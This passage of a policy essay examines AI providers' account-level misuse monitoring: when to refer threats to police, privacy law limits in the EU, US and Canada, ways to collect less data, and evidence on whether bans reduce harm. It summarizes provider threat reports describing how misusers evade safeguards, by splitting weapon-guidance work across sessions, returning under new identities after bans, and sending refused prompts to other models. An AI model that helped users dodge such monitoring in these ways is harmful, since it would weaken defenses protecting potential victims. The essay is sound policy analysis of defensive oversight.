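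Without those 50 officers, the police would have to skim the reports. If that reduced the share of attacks they prevent from 25 to 10 percent, the broadest trigger would prevent one attack a year. The credible trigger prevents 1.5 with a twentieth of the reports. The Norwegian security service had the attacker's name on a list for seven months, and a longer list would not have helped.

OpenAI's current policy falls between the imminent and credible triggers. The risk has to be imminent, but a user need not say when or where. This makes "imminent" hard to apply, because a reviewer who doesn't know the planned date has to infer the timing from the user's state of mind. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attack came eight months after the conversations OpenAI reviewed. O'Leary's statement that the new criteria would cover that account suggests that OpenAI now interprets "imminent" quite loosely.

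Hindsight may make the looser rule look better than it is, because one account is now known to have belonged to a killer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts with similar conversations belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The review that Solomon requested could provide that number. The case for the new criteria is strong if they would have added 50 referrals over the past year, but the police could not have dealt with an extra 50,000.

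The harm to innocent people depends on how the police respond. With the credible trigger in the example, the provider would report 994 people a year who planned nothing. A records check or a phone call would be unpleasant for most of them, but armed officers at the door could be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. This was a common objection when readers learned in 2025 that OpenAI might contact the police (Futurism). Someone could also impersonate an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT so that the police would raid the enemy's home. In a referral, the provider should therefore explain how it knows who the user is, how sure it is, and what innocent explanations its reviewers considered.

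A provider could also separate urgent cases from the rest, as banks do when they phone about a crime in progress and send a written report about everything else. It would report imminent threats to the police at once. It could refer credible but less urgent threats first to threat assessment specialists, who might suggest a visit from a mental health worker instead of a police officer.

All three triggers concern violence, so none would lead a provider to report the plumber, even though his or her list has the names and phone numbers of 200 possible victims. Calling the police fraud unit might keep several of them from losing their pensions. But the US exception for emergency disclosures covers only danger of death or serious physical injury, so the provider would need another legal basis to hand over the conversations.

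## Keeping within privacy law

A US statute requires drug distributors to track pharmacies' orders and to obey privacy law while doing so, as the DEA points out in its guidance. No such statute requires most monitoring by AI providers, so a provider has to find its own legal grounds for analyzing a user's history, keeping it, letting software act on it and passing it to anyone else.

### Analyzing a user's history

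The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a chat history or a risk score attached to an account. A company needs a legal ground to use it. Banks and sellers of explosives precursors can rely on their legal duty to monitor, but an AI provider will usually have to rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6. The provider must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the user's interests must not outweigh the provider's.

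A provider can easily show a legitimate aim, because the GDPR's preamble accepts preventing fraud and protecting computer networks as legitimate interests. Showing that the monitoring is necessary is harder. The provider has to use a less intrusive method if one would work about as well, and the principle of data minimization limits it to the data its purpose requires. It could argue that no filter that checks each request separately would have detected the plumber's progression from invoices to telephone scripts. That is a good argument for having software compare the conversations, but it does little to justify having employees read three months of invoices.

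The provider's purpose also matters. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a private company cannot in principle treat helping the police to detect crime as its own legitimate interest, because this is unrelated to its business. A legal duty could justify such work. Without one, a provider has a stronger legal case for monitoring to enforce its own rules and reporting the occasional crime it finds than for searching accounts for police leads. The preamble also allows this occasional reporting.

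Article 9 may be a bigger obstacle. It generally forbids companies from processing data about health, religion, politics or sex life, and it has no exception for legitimate interests. In the Meta case, the court added that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item extends the ban to all of them. A year of someone's chatbot conversations will almost certainly contain one. The provider could ask for explicit consent, but a fraudster would refuse. It could try to exclude health conversations from monitoring, but then it would also miss questions about lethal doses. The case of the woman asking about her father's morphine shows how hard it is to separate the two.

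Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offenses only under official control or where a law permits it with safeguards. It is less clear whether the article covers mere suspicion. British law, which kept the GDPR's wording after Brexit, expressly includes alleged offenses. A provider can reduce the risk of falling under the article by recording what a user did and which of the provider's rules this broke, instead of labeling the user a fraudster. The risk is greatest for a register of suspected misusers shared by several providers, because it would closely resemble a private criminal record.

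In the United States, no general federal privacy law stops a provider from analyzing its users' conversations. The provider mainly has to keep its promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a misleading privacy policy as deception. Canadian law relies more on consent and also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. British Columbia's privacy commissioner doubts that consent still works, and in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* he compared it to being dropped into a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and controls that may not be connected to anything (Harvey, 2026). A user who clicked "I agree" two years ago has probably never thought about account-level monitoring.

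### How long to keep it

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The law doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to be able to justify each retention period.

The 30-day retention limits on OpenAI's standard abuse logs and on some of AWS's traffic apply to businesses that build on the models. Consumer conversations are usually kept longer because people want to return to them. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Under its 2025 consumer policy, Anthropic could keep conversations it flagged as violations for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

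A provider that keeps scores this long should at least stop using them against a user once the text behind them is gone, unless a person confirmed the scores before then.

A court can also make a provider keep or hand over data. In January 2026, a federal judge, Sidney Stein, upheld orders for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that are suing it over copyright. OpenAI had argued that this would expose people with no connection to the case. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Stein found the safeguards adequate because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited who could see the conversations. He also thought users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily given to OpenAI than people have in secretly recorded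 phone calls.

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations be released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She withheld the parts that give guidance on explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley called the reference vague and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. Anything a provider stores for monitoring may one day be read by people the user never expected, though this case is exceptional and few people would want these logs hidden from the victims' families.

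Some business customers avoid the problem by arranging for the provider to keep none of their data. A law firm or hospital may have little choice because of its duties of confidentiality. European law is another reason for this arrangement. When a business uses an AI model to handle its customers' data, the provider normally acts only on the business's instructions. If the provider also uses the data to enforce its own rules, it may become legally responsible for that use and need its own legal basis for it.

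Without stored data, the running total and the checklist have nothing to add to, and every conversation looks like the first. The plumber could spend all year preparing a fraud through such a customer's account without triggering anything. The provider has a few ways to compensate:

- It can investigate the business before granting the exemption, much as distributors interview a pharmacist before the first sale.
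- It can require the business to monitor its own users, since the business may keep records that the provider does not.
- It can keep a count of classifier results without the text, if the contract allows this.
- It can use a system such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reveals little more than the severity of an alert.

All but the last two of these depend on the business being honest. A criminal who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to apply for an exemption, so providers should be at least as careful in granting exemptions as in handling everyone else's data.

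### Letting software decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible for the automated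 step. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The ruling could affect an AI provider that sends scores to others. Azure's tool for business customers lists the end users with the worst weighted scores. If a retailer using the tool cut off everyone on the list without looking further, the scoring might count as the decision. The same could happen if one provider closed accounts whenever another sent it a warning.

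A decision still counts as automated if a human reviewer merely clicks "confirm". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees were involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated. The case is closer to a chatbot ban than SCHUFA's is, although the drivers lost their livelihoods.

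Whether a ban has a significant effect therefore depends largely on what the user loses. Closing a free account that someone used twice probably doesn't have one, but closing the account a programmer's business runs on probably does. Anthropic could argue that automated bans are necessary for its contracts because nobody could review 63,000 a day by hand. Even if a court agreed, users would still be entitled to human review, to give their side and to contest the decision. An appeal that a person actually decides would provide all of this, but only for users who know about it. The rule is stricter for decisions based on health or other sensitive data, which normally require explicit consent or a specific law.

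European users may also learn more about how their scores work than a provider wants to disclose. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of her credit score, and in February 2025 the CJEU held that she could demand an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to calculate it. If a company says this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person gets. A provider probably would not have to publish its exact threshold, but it could not simply refuse to discuss its safeguards.

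### What the court required of airline screening

No European court has ruled on account-level monitoring of chatbots, and the closest case is about airline passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines give governments each passenger's name, itinerary, payment details and baggage information. A national office compares these records with police databases and with patterns it chose in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Nearly everyone it screens is innocent, as are nearly all chatbot users.

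A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the system. In June 2022, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), governments must limit these powers to what is strictly necessary.

False matches were central to the CJEU's reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The judgment cites European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the software turned out to be false matches when officials checked. The court therefore required a person to review every match individually before the authorities act on it. Reviewers need clear, objective rules for accepting or rejecting a match, and must record their reviews so that others can check them.

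The court also required the patterns to be specific to the crimes in question, to avoid discrimination, and to take account of facts that point toward innocence as well as guilt. It barred the office from using machine learning that changes the criteria or their weights without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* highlights this restriction as aimed at self-learning algorithms. The court worried that passengers could not effectively challenge a result if nobody could explain why a program had flagged them.

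The court also rejected the rule that governments could keep every passenger's records for five years. After six months, they may keep only the records of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by a member of the European Parliament who campaigned against mass retention, welcomed the six-month limit as protection from general suspicion.

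These rules do not bind an AI provider directly. The court was judging a law that forces airlines to hand over data to the state, and police may stop a passenger who matches a pattern. A provider that monitors for its own purposes can close an account but cannot arrest anyone, and its users can go elsewhere. But a conversation about an illness reveals far more about a person than a baggage record does. The GDPR also requires a company to weigh its needs against the effect on the user, and a court asked to weigh them would probably look at the passenger case.

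Human review is the requirement most likely to carry over to providers. In the earlier example, only 1 in 480 of the checklist's flags was right, so they would be far less reliable than the airline flags. A provider that automatically shut down every flagged account would struggle to justify giving its users less protection than air passengers.

The limit on machine learning is harder to apply to misuse detection. Isak and Dressman's checklist would fit it well, because experts choose the components in advance and a reviewer can see which ones led to the flag. A baseline that follows each user's habits changes constantly, but its formula stays the same, so a provider can still explain the result. A classifier that retrains itself every night on the latest bans would be much more doubtful, because mistaken bans might shape the criteria it uses the next day.

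If the EU ordered chatbot companies to screen all their users for signs of crime, the passenger case would fully apply. Lawmakers would have to limit the search to serious offenses and justify keeping any data for long, and even then searching private conversations might go too far.

### Telling the police or another company

In the EU, a provider can pass on a user's data when someone's life depends on it, or when a law requires a report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act might require one, if it applies to chatbots. Sending another provider a list of suspicious accounts needs a separate justification, and Article 10 of the GDPR makes it risky to describe the account holders as criminals.

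The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications to disclose their contents, with exceptions that FindLaw reproduces. In an emergency, a provider may disclose communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that:

1. someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury,
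2. the emergency requires disclosure without delay, and
3. the communications relate to that emergency.

The second condition helps explain why OpenAI requires an imminent threat. A user who describes a grudge and a gun but seems in no hurry to act may be dangerous without creating an emergency in this sense. If the Act covers chatbots, a provider that adopted the "credible threat" trigger would therefore risk breaking the law with some of its reports. The Act also makes an exception for consent, and the provider might argue that users consented by accepting its terms, but a court could doubt whether a clause in a long document was real consent.

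The exception is also limited to disclosures to "governmental" bodies, which the Act defines as American federal, state and local ones. On a strict reading, an American provider wanting to warn the RCMP about a Canadian user would have to go through an American agency or find a different exception. The provider also couldn't use this exception to send the conversations to a private team of threat assessment specialists, unless the team worked for the provider.

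The plumber's case would need a different exception. One exception allows a provider to tell the police about contents that appear to concern a crime, but only if the provider obtained them inadvertently. It could hardly claim to have inadvertently obtained conversations found by a system it built to find fraud. Another exception allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights and property, but this would be more useful against the operators who copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts than against someone who defrauds retired people.

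The Act places looser limits on sharing account records that do not reveal what anyone said. A provider may generally give these records to other companies, but may give them to the government only when an exception applies. Payment details and network addresses are therefore easier to share than conversations.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Its definitions date from when the main examples of covered services were email and rented computer storage. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers thought many chatbots were probably covered. *From Prompt to Production*, in a Colorado lawyers' journal, argues that the Act probably prevents civil litigants from getting conversations by subpoena. Stanford CIS (2026) found an affidavit in which a federal agent seemed to treat OpenAI as covered, though one agent's view carries little legal weight.

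There are two good arguments that the Act does not protect chatbot conversations. First, a chatbot company, unlike an email service, does not carry messages to somebody else, because its own model is the recipient. Second, for services that store or process data, the Act protects contents only if the provider is not authorized to access them to provide services other than storage or processing. Conversations may therefore fall outside that protection if the company's terms allow it to train models on them.

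Judge Corley's December ruling slightly favors the second view. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, and she held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that ChatGPT falls outside the Act. OpenAI had the burden of proof, and the dispute was about public access to court documents.

Either answer would have benefits and drawbacks for users. If the Act covers chatbots, police generally need a warrant to get conversations, and providers can volunteer them only under an exception. If it does not, providers have more freedom to warn the police about a dangerous user, but also to hand over a harmless user's conversations.

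Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), gives providers more freedom to disclose information about users. A company may, on its own initiative and without the person's consent, give information about someone to a government body if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. This exception includes nonviolent crimes, so it could cover the plumber's list of 200 names. A company may also share information with another company to prevent fraud, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose.

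PIPEDA has a separate exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A company that discloses information under this exception must tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. That notice is fair to a user who was only writing a thriller, but it could warn one who was planning an attack, so a provider would have good reason to use the crime exception when it can.

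In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reported four regulators' findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its models, and identified problems with consent and transparency. The findings do not establish how far a provider may search conversations for misuse. An earlier Canadian bill, C-27, would have allowed some uses of data on the basis of legitimate interests, as in Europe. Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, thinks the case shows that this exception would have been awkward to apply.

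British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been investigating OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting since June 2026. The inquiry concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether those answers might influence behavior. The commissioner ordered the company to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI had also refused to give the provincial government the attacker's chat history, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

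In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that if the government plays a role, it will have to define the threshold for disclosure very narrowly. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, has proposed that a judge should decide when the authorities can get personal information. A judge would protect users from excessive government requests, but could not act quickly enough if a provider found a threat to be carried out the next morning. Taylor Owen of McGill University points out that companies already monitor conversations without such a law, and nobody outside the companies knows on what terms.

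### Why a duty to search could ruin prosecutions

After a preventable attack, it seems natural to demand a law that makes providers search for threats. In the United States, such a law could help guilty people escape conviction:

1. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant based on evidence about a particular person or place.
2. It does not restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, so prosecutors can use what the company finds.
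3. If a law orders the company to search, a court may treat it as the government's agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to railroads that tested workers for drugs under federal rules, though it found the tests reasonable.
4. Scanning everyone's conversations could then amount to a government search of millions of people without a warrant.
5. If a court found the search unlawful, it could exclude the conversations from a trial, along with evidence that the police found by following them up.

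*United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 appeals court decision, shows how an organization that looks private can fall under these rules. AOL's software recognized one of four images attached to an email as known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, the nonprofit that receives such reports, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, partly because federal law gave it special duties and powers. NCMEC had searched further than AOL by opening the email and the other three attachments.

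Ackerman did not go free, because courts later decided that the investigators had acted in good faith. But if a law had ordered AOL to search, the original match would have had the same problem. Congress avoided this in section 2258A, the child abuse statute, by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Appeals courts have relied on this distinction when defendants argued that a company's scanning made it an agent of the police.

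The same rule affects how a provider should prepare a referral. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images to known ones, but no employee had looked at them. The appeals court held that a police officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases, but their reasoning depends on how reliably software recognizes exact copies of an image, and no classifier can recognize a threat with that certainty. A provider should therefore have a person read the relevant conversations before sending them. If the reviewer read only four of 300, the provider should send those four and let the police get a warrant for the rest.

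Banks have to monitor their customers, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutionally protected privacy in the records their bank keeps, because they gave the information to the bank. Judge Stein's comments about ChatGPT users follow similar reasoning. But according to Best Lawyers, the Court's recent *Chatrie* decision means that people do not give up their privacy just because they hand data to a company to use its service. The site cautions that the decision does not cover chatbot conversations. If courts extend it to those conversations, Congress would have much less freedom to require AI providers to monitor their users as banks do.

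### Ways to see less

A provider can reduce its legal risk by collecting less or by limiting who sees it. The plumber's case shows what each method costs:

| Method | What the provider has | What it could notice about the plumber | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior data without content | Times and numbers of requests, sign-in and payment details | Very little, because the number of requests barely changes | Cannot tell a harmful project from ordinary work at the same pace |
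| Scores in place of text | A subject and a severity level for each conversation | A move from invoices to bank security, if the system tracks that subject | Nobody can check a score after the text is gone |
| Short retention | All the text, for perhaps 30 days | Two or three of the odd questions at a time | Forgets slow projects |
| Restricted reviewer access | All the text, which a few people may open after a flag | The whole progression | A court or a thief can still get everything |

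None of these exempts the provider from the GDPR. Replacing the plumber's name with a code does not make the data anonymous if the provider can still match the code to the account, which it must do to act on any misuse it finds.

Behavior data are the least intrusive and work well against large automated operations, such as the accounts that copied Claude. Scores are the better compromise for slow projects. They reveal less than conversations, though a score such as "self-harm, severe" can be more damaging than many sentences. A provider could reduce this risk by scoring only the subjects it needs to track.

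Restricting access does little to protect users' privacy unless someone checks that the limits are followed. When OpenAI had to preserve conversations for the copyright case, it said it stored them separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open them, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*. A provider could make misuse reviews auditable too by recording who opened an account, which flag justified opening it and how much the reviewer read.

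These methods work best together. Suppose a provider with 10 million users deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has reason to suspect the user, and keeps scores for six months. If a checklist flag alone counts as a reason, the provider would keep the conversations of about 358,000 people, all but 750 of them innocent. That is far fewer than 10 million, but such a flag falls well short of the objective evidence that the CJEU required for keeping passengers' records.

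A second automated check would reduce the number of users whose conversations are stored beyond the normal period. If it confirmed 80 percent of the correct flags and only 4 percent of the false ones, the provider would keep the text of about 14,900 accounts, or 1 in 670, including 600 misusers. About 24 out of 25 of those users would still be innocent, so a person should review each account soon and delete the text if the suspicion proves unfounded.

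The provider also doesn't have to keep a whole account. It could save only the conversations that led to the flag and any in which the user explains their purpose. If it saved the plumber's request for a telephone script but deleted the message about the mother who lost her savings, the plumber would look much guiltier to the reviewer.

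## Measuring whether monitoring reduces harm

In the last example, the provider kept the conversations of about 14,900 flagged users, about 14,300 of whom were innocent. That is worth accepting only if the monitoring prevents a lot of harm, and providers publish very little evidence on whether it does.

Providers mostly publish the number of accounts they ban. In the plumber's case, the flag in June shows that the system detected something, and the suspension in July shows that the provider acted. The harm prevented is the money that the 200 people on the list would otherwise have lost. That could be a large sum if the plumber was planning a fraud and gave up, but it is zero if the plumber got the scripts from another chatbot the same afternoon. The provider's records would be the same in both cases.

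A rise in bans is also hard to interpret. Misuse may have increased, detection may have improved, or one group may have been banned repeatedly as it opened new accounts. The nearly eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in early 2026 could reflect any of these. To measure harm prevented, a provider would need to know what its users would have done without the monitoring. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for similar people or places without monitoring to compare with.

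### Fewer laboratories, the same drug use

The best studies of this kind concern methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examined a government effort in mid-1995 that disrupted the supply of the drug's chemical ingredients. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

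Cutting off an ingredient can therefore reduce harm a great deal, but the effects were temporary, and the cut in supply was exceptionally large and sudden. This case provides little evidence about what happens when shops start checking their customers.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, came closer to answering that question. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made stores keep it out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook. The laws started on different dates, so the economists could compare the change in a state that had just adopted one with the change over the same months in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends.

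The comparison mattered because police were already finding fewer laboratories before the laws began. By 2007, the number had fallen by more than half, and anyone looking only at the counts before and after the laws would have credited them with the whole drop. The economists attributed a 36 percent fall to the laws, or about 5 fewer laboratories per state per month from an average of 13.9.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the laws |
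|---|---|
| Laboratories found | Down 36% |
| Production capacity within the state | Down 26% (17 to 28% under other assumptions) |
| Price, about $49 a gram beforehand | No significant change |
| Purity | If anything, slightly higher |
| Positive drug tests at work | No change, and the data rule out one of 10% or more |
| Positive drug tests in hospitals | No significant change, though the estimate is less precise |
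| Arrests for possession or sale | No clear change |

The likely explanation is that Mexican producers replaced the supply lost from small American laboratories, which had made only a minority of the drug. One estimate put the share of the supply from large laboratories, most of them in Mexico, at 65 percent just before the state laws and 80 percent afterward.

Whether the laws worked depends on which harm one counts. They reduced the number of home methamphetamine laboratories, which was a benefit because these laboratories leave toxic waste. They did not measurably reduce methamphetamine use, and they required millions of people with colds to show identification to buy medicine.

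Later evidence is similar. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law requiring a prescription for cold medicine and concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably won't affect drug use much, since production may shift out of state. The number of laboratories began to rise again, partly because of smurfing, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013).

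These studies are only partly about monitoring. States adopted purchase limits, identity checks, locked cabinets and logbooks at nearly the same time, so Dobkin and colleagues measured the combined effect of these measures and could not isolate the effect of logbooks.

They also warn that the number of laboratories investigators find can be a misleading measure of how many exist. Some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, which may have made the remaining laboratories easier to discover. If the number of laboratories falls by half and each one becomes 10 percent more likely to be found, the number found falls by only 45 percent. The distortion could be much larger for an AI provider. If misuse halved while a better monitor tripled the share it caught, bans would rise by 50 percent.

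### Opioids and explosives

Comparable studies of opioid order monitoring and the EU's explosives rules are hard to find and would be difficult to carry out. The three largest distributors introduced their new opioid thresholds nationwide in July 2022, which left few unaffected places for comparison.

Overdose deaths are also a poor measure of whether monitoring works. Brookings (2024) found that American overdose deaths had roughly doubled every eight years for four decades, a trend "apparently impervious" to changes in policy. Illegal fentanyl had meanwhile saturated many drug markets. If a distributor's threshold kept pills from a person with an addiction, that person could buy fentanyl instead, and the distributor's records would show only the blocked order.

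Bombings are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether monitoring reduces them. Suppose a country averages two bombings a year, and effective new rules would cut that average to one. Even if the rules did nothing, there would be about a 41 percent chance of one bombing or none in a given year. Over five years, the expected total would be 10 bombings without the rules and 5 with them, but there would still be a 7 percent chance of 5 or fewer if the rules were useless. For biological weapons, where the expected number of attacks is far below one a year, no provider will be able to prove that its monitoring works by counting attacks.

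### What the threat reports show

AI providers have published nothing like the methamphetamine study. Their main evidence comes from threat reports, which describe selected cases of misuse and how the company responded.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

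A request-level filter would have recorded the October refusal as a success. Only the later conversation showed that the refusal had not stopped the campaign. But the campaign achieved very little, so even a refusal that ended it would have prevented little harm. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and according to the user's own report, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

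Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more dangerous group, in northern Yemen, that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group divided the work among many sessions so that no single session would reveal what the work was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to work out why.

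The group lost a source of help when Anthropic banned the accounts, but it kept what it had already built, including simulation software that runs offline without Claude. Anthropic does not estimate how long the ban set the group back, and people outside Yemen may be unable to.

In another of Anthropic's cases, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

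These cases are good evidence that watching accounts over time can uncover projects that aren't visible in any single request, but they give little indication of how much harm this prevents. Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse, and neither company estimates how much misuse it missed. Anthropic's separate study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity also leaves out missed misuse, since it covers only people Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyze.

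The evidence on the amount of damage is also weak. OpenAI says that a romance scam run from Cambodia may have made thousands of dollars a day, but this figure is based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

Even a reliable measure of an operation's impact would not show what the ban achieved. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America 5 on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the material their front organization published was original research by local staff, who apparently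 did not know whom they worked for. Losing ChatGPT may therefore have affected little beyond the quality of the operators' internal reports.

### What a delay is worth

A ban can prevent harm even if the user comes back, because getting a new account takes time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could put a number on this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it measures safeguards by the time they cost such a person:

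1. A team of testers tries to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long it takes.
2. When the developer would have banned a tester, it leaves the account open and adds time to that tester's score.
3. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.
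4. The developer combines the results with experts' estimates of how long misusers keep trying and how their chance of success grows.

The expected harm per year is then:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after t days. Safeguards delay success. Without them, a misuser who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the misuser reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days. The model's contribution to the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

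Suppose a harmful project takes 30 days with an AI model and 90 days without one. A hundred people start it, and half of those remaining give up every 30 days. The provider bans an account after a fixed number of days of work. Each ban delays the misuser by a fixed number of days, except that a ban on the last day of the project has no effect.

| When the provider bans the account | Days lost per ban | Bans before the end | Total days | People who finish |
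|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| After 10 days of work | 1 | 2 | 32 | 48 |
| After 5 days of work | 1 | 5 | 35 | 45 |
| After 10 days of work | 7 | 2 | 44 | 36 |
| After 5 days of work | 7 | 5 | 65 | 22 |
| No AI model available | None | 0 | 90 | 12 or 13 |

People in this example can return after every ban, but fewer than half as many finish when detection is quick and each ban delays them by a week. Quick detection helps little when a new account takes only a day to get. Strict identity checks also lose much of their value when detection is slow, because the misuser faces them only twice.

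Bans can delay the project only up to the 90 days it would take without the model. The five bans would reach that limit if each added 12 days. More bans would add no further delay, because the misuser would be better off working alone.

The fixed delay is the weakest assumption. A misuser can keep working while locked out, and an organized group can prepare spare accounts. Anthropic once banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. The company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, so the delay was close to zero. A week's delay is more believable for a lone novice who has to find another person's identity documents.

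Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, since the user may have the answers before any ban. For slower projects, delay gives the provider time to repair its safeguards. In one simulation, risk became unacceptable three months after a jailbreak appeared that defeated every safeguard. The developer in their example promises to respond within one month, but both the simulation's inputs and the one-month period are illustrative.

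### Whether misusers simply switch

Monitoring prevents less harm if determined users move to another provider, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. This is the usual objection to it. If s is the share of stopped misusers who switch, and e is the harm each does with the substitute as a fraction of the harm they would have done if not stopped, then monitoring prevents a share 1 − s × e of the harm this group would have done. If 70 percent switch and the substitute lets them do 60 percent as much harm, monitoring still prevents 58 percent. For methamphetamine use, s × e was apparently close to 1.

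Some AI users do switch to other models. The operator of the chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. The Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's February report used DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers, where OpenAI could not see or refuse the requests.

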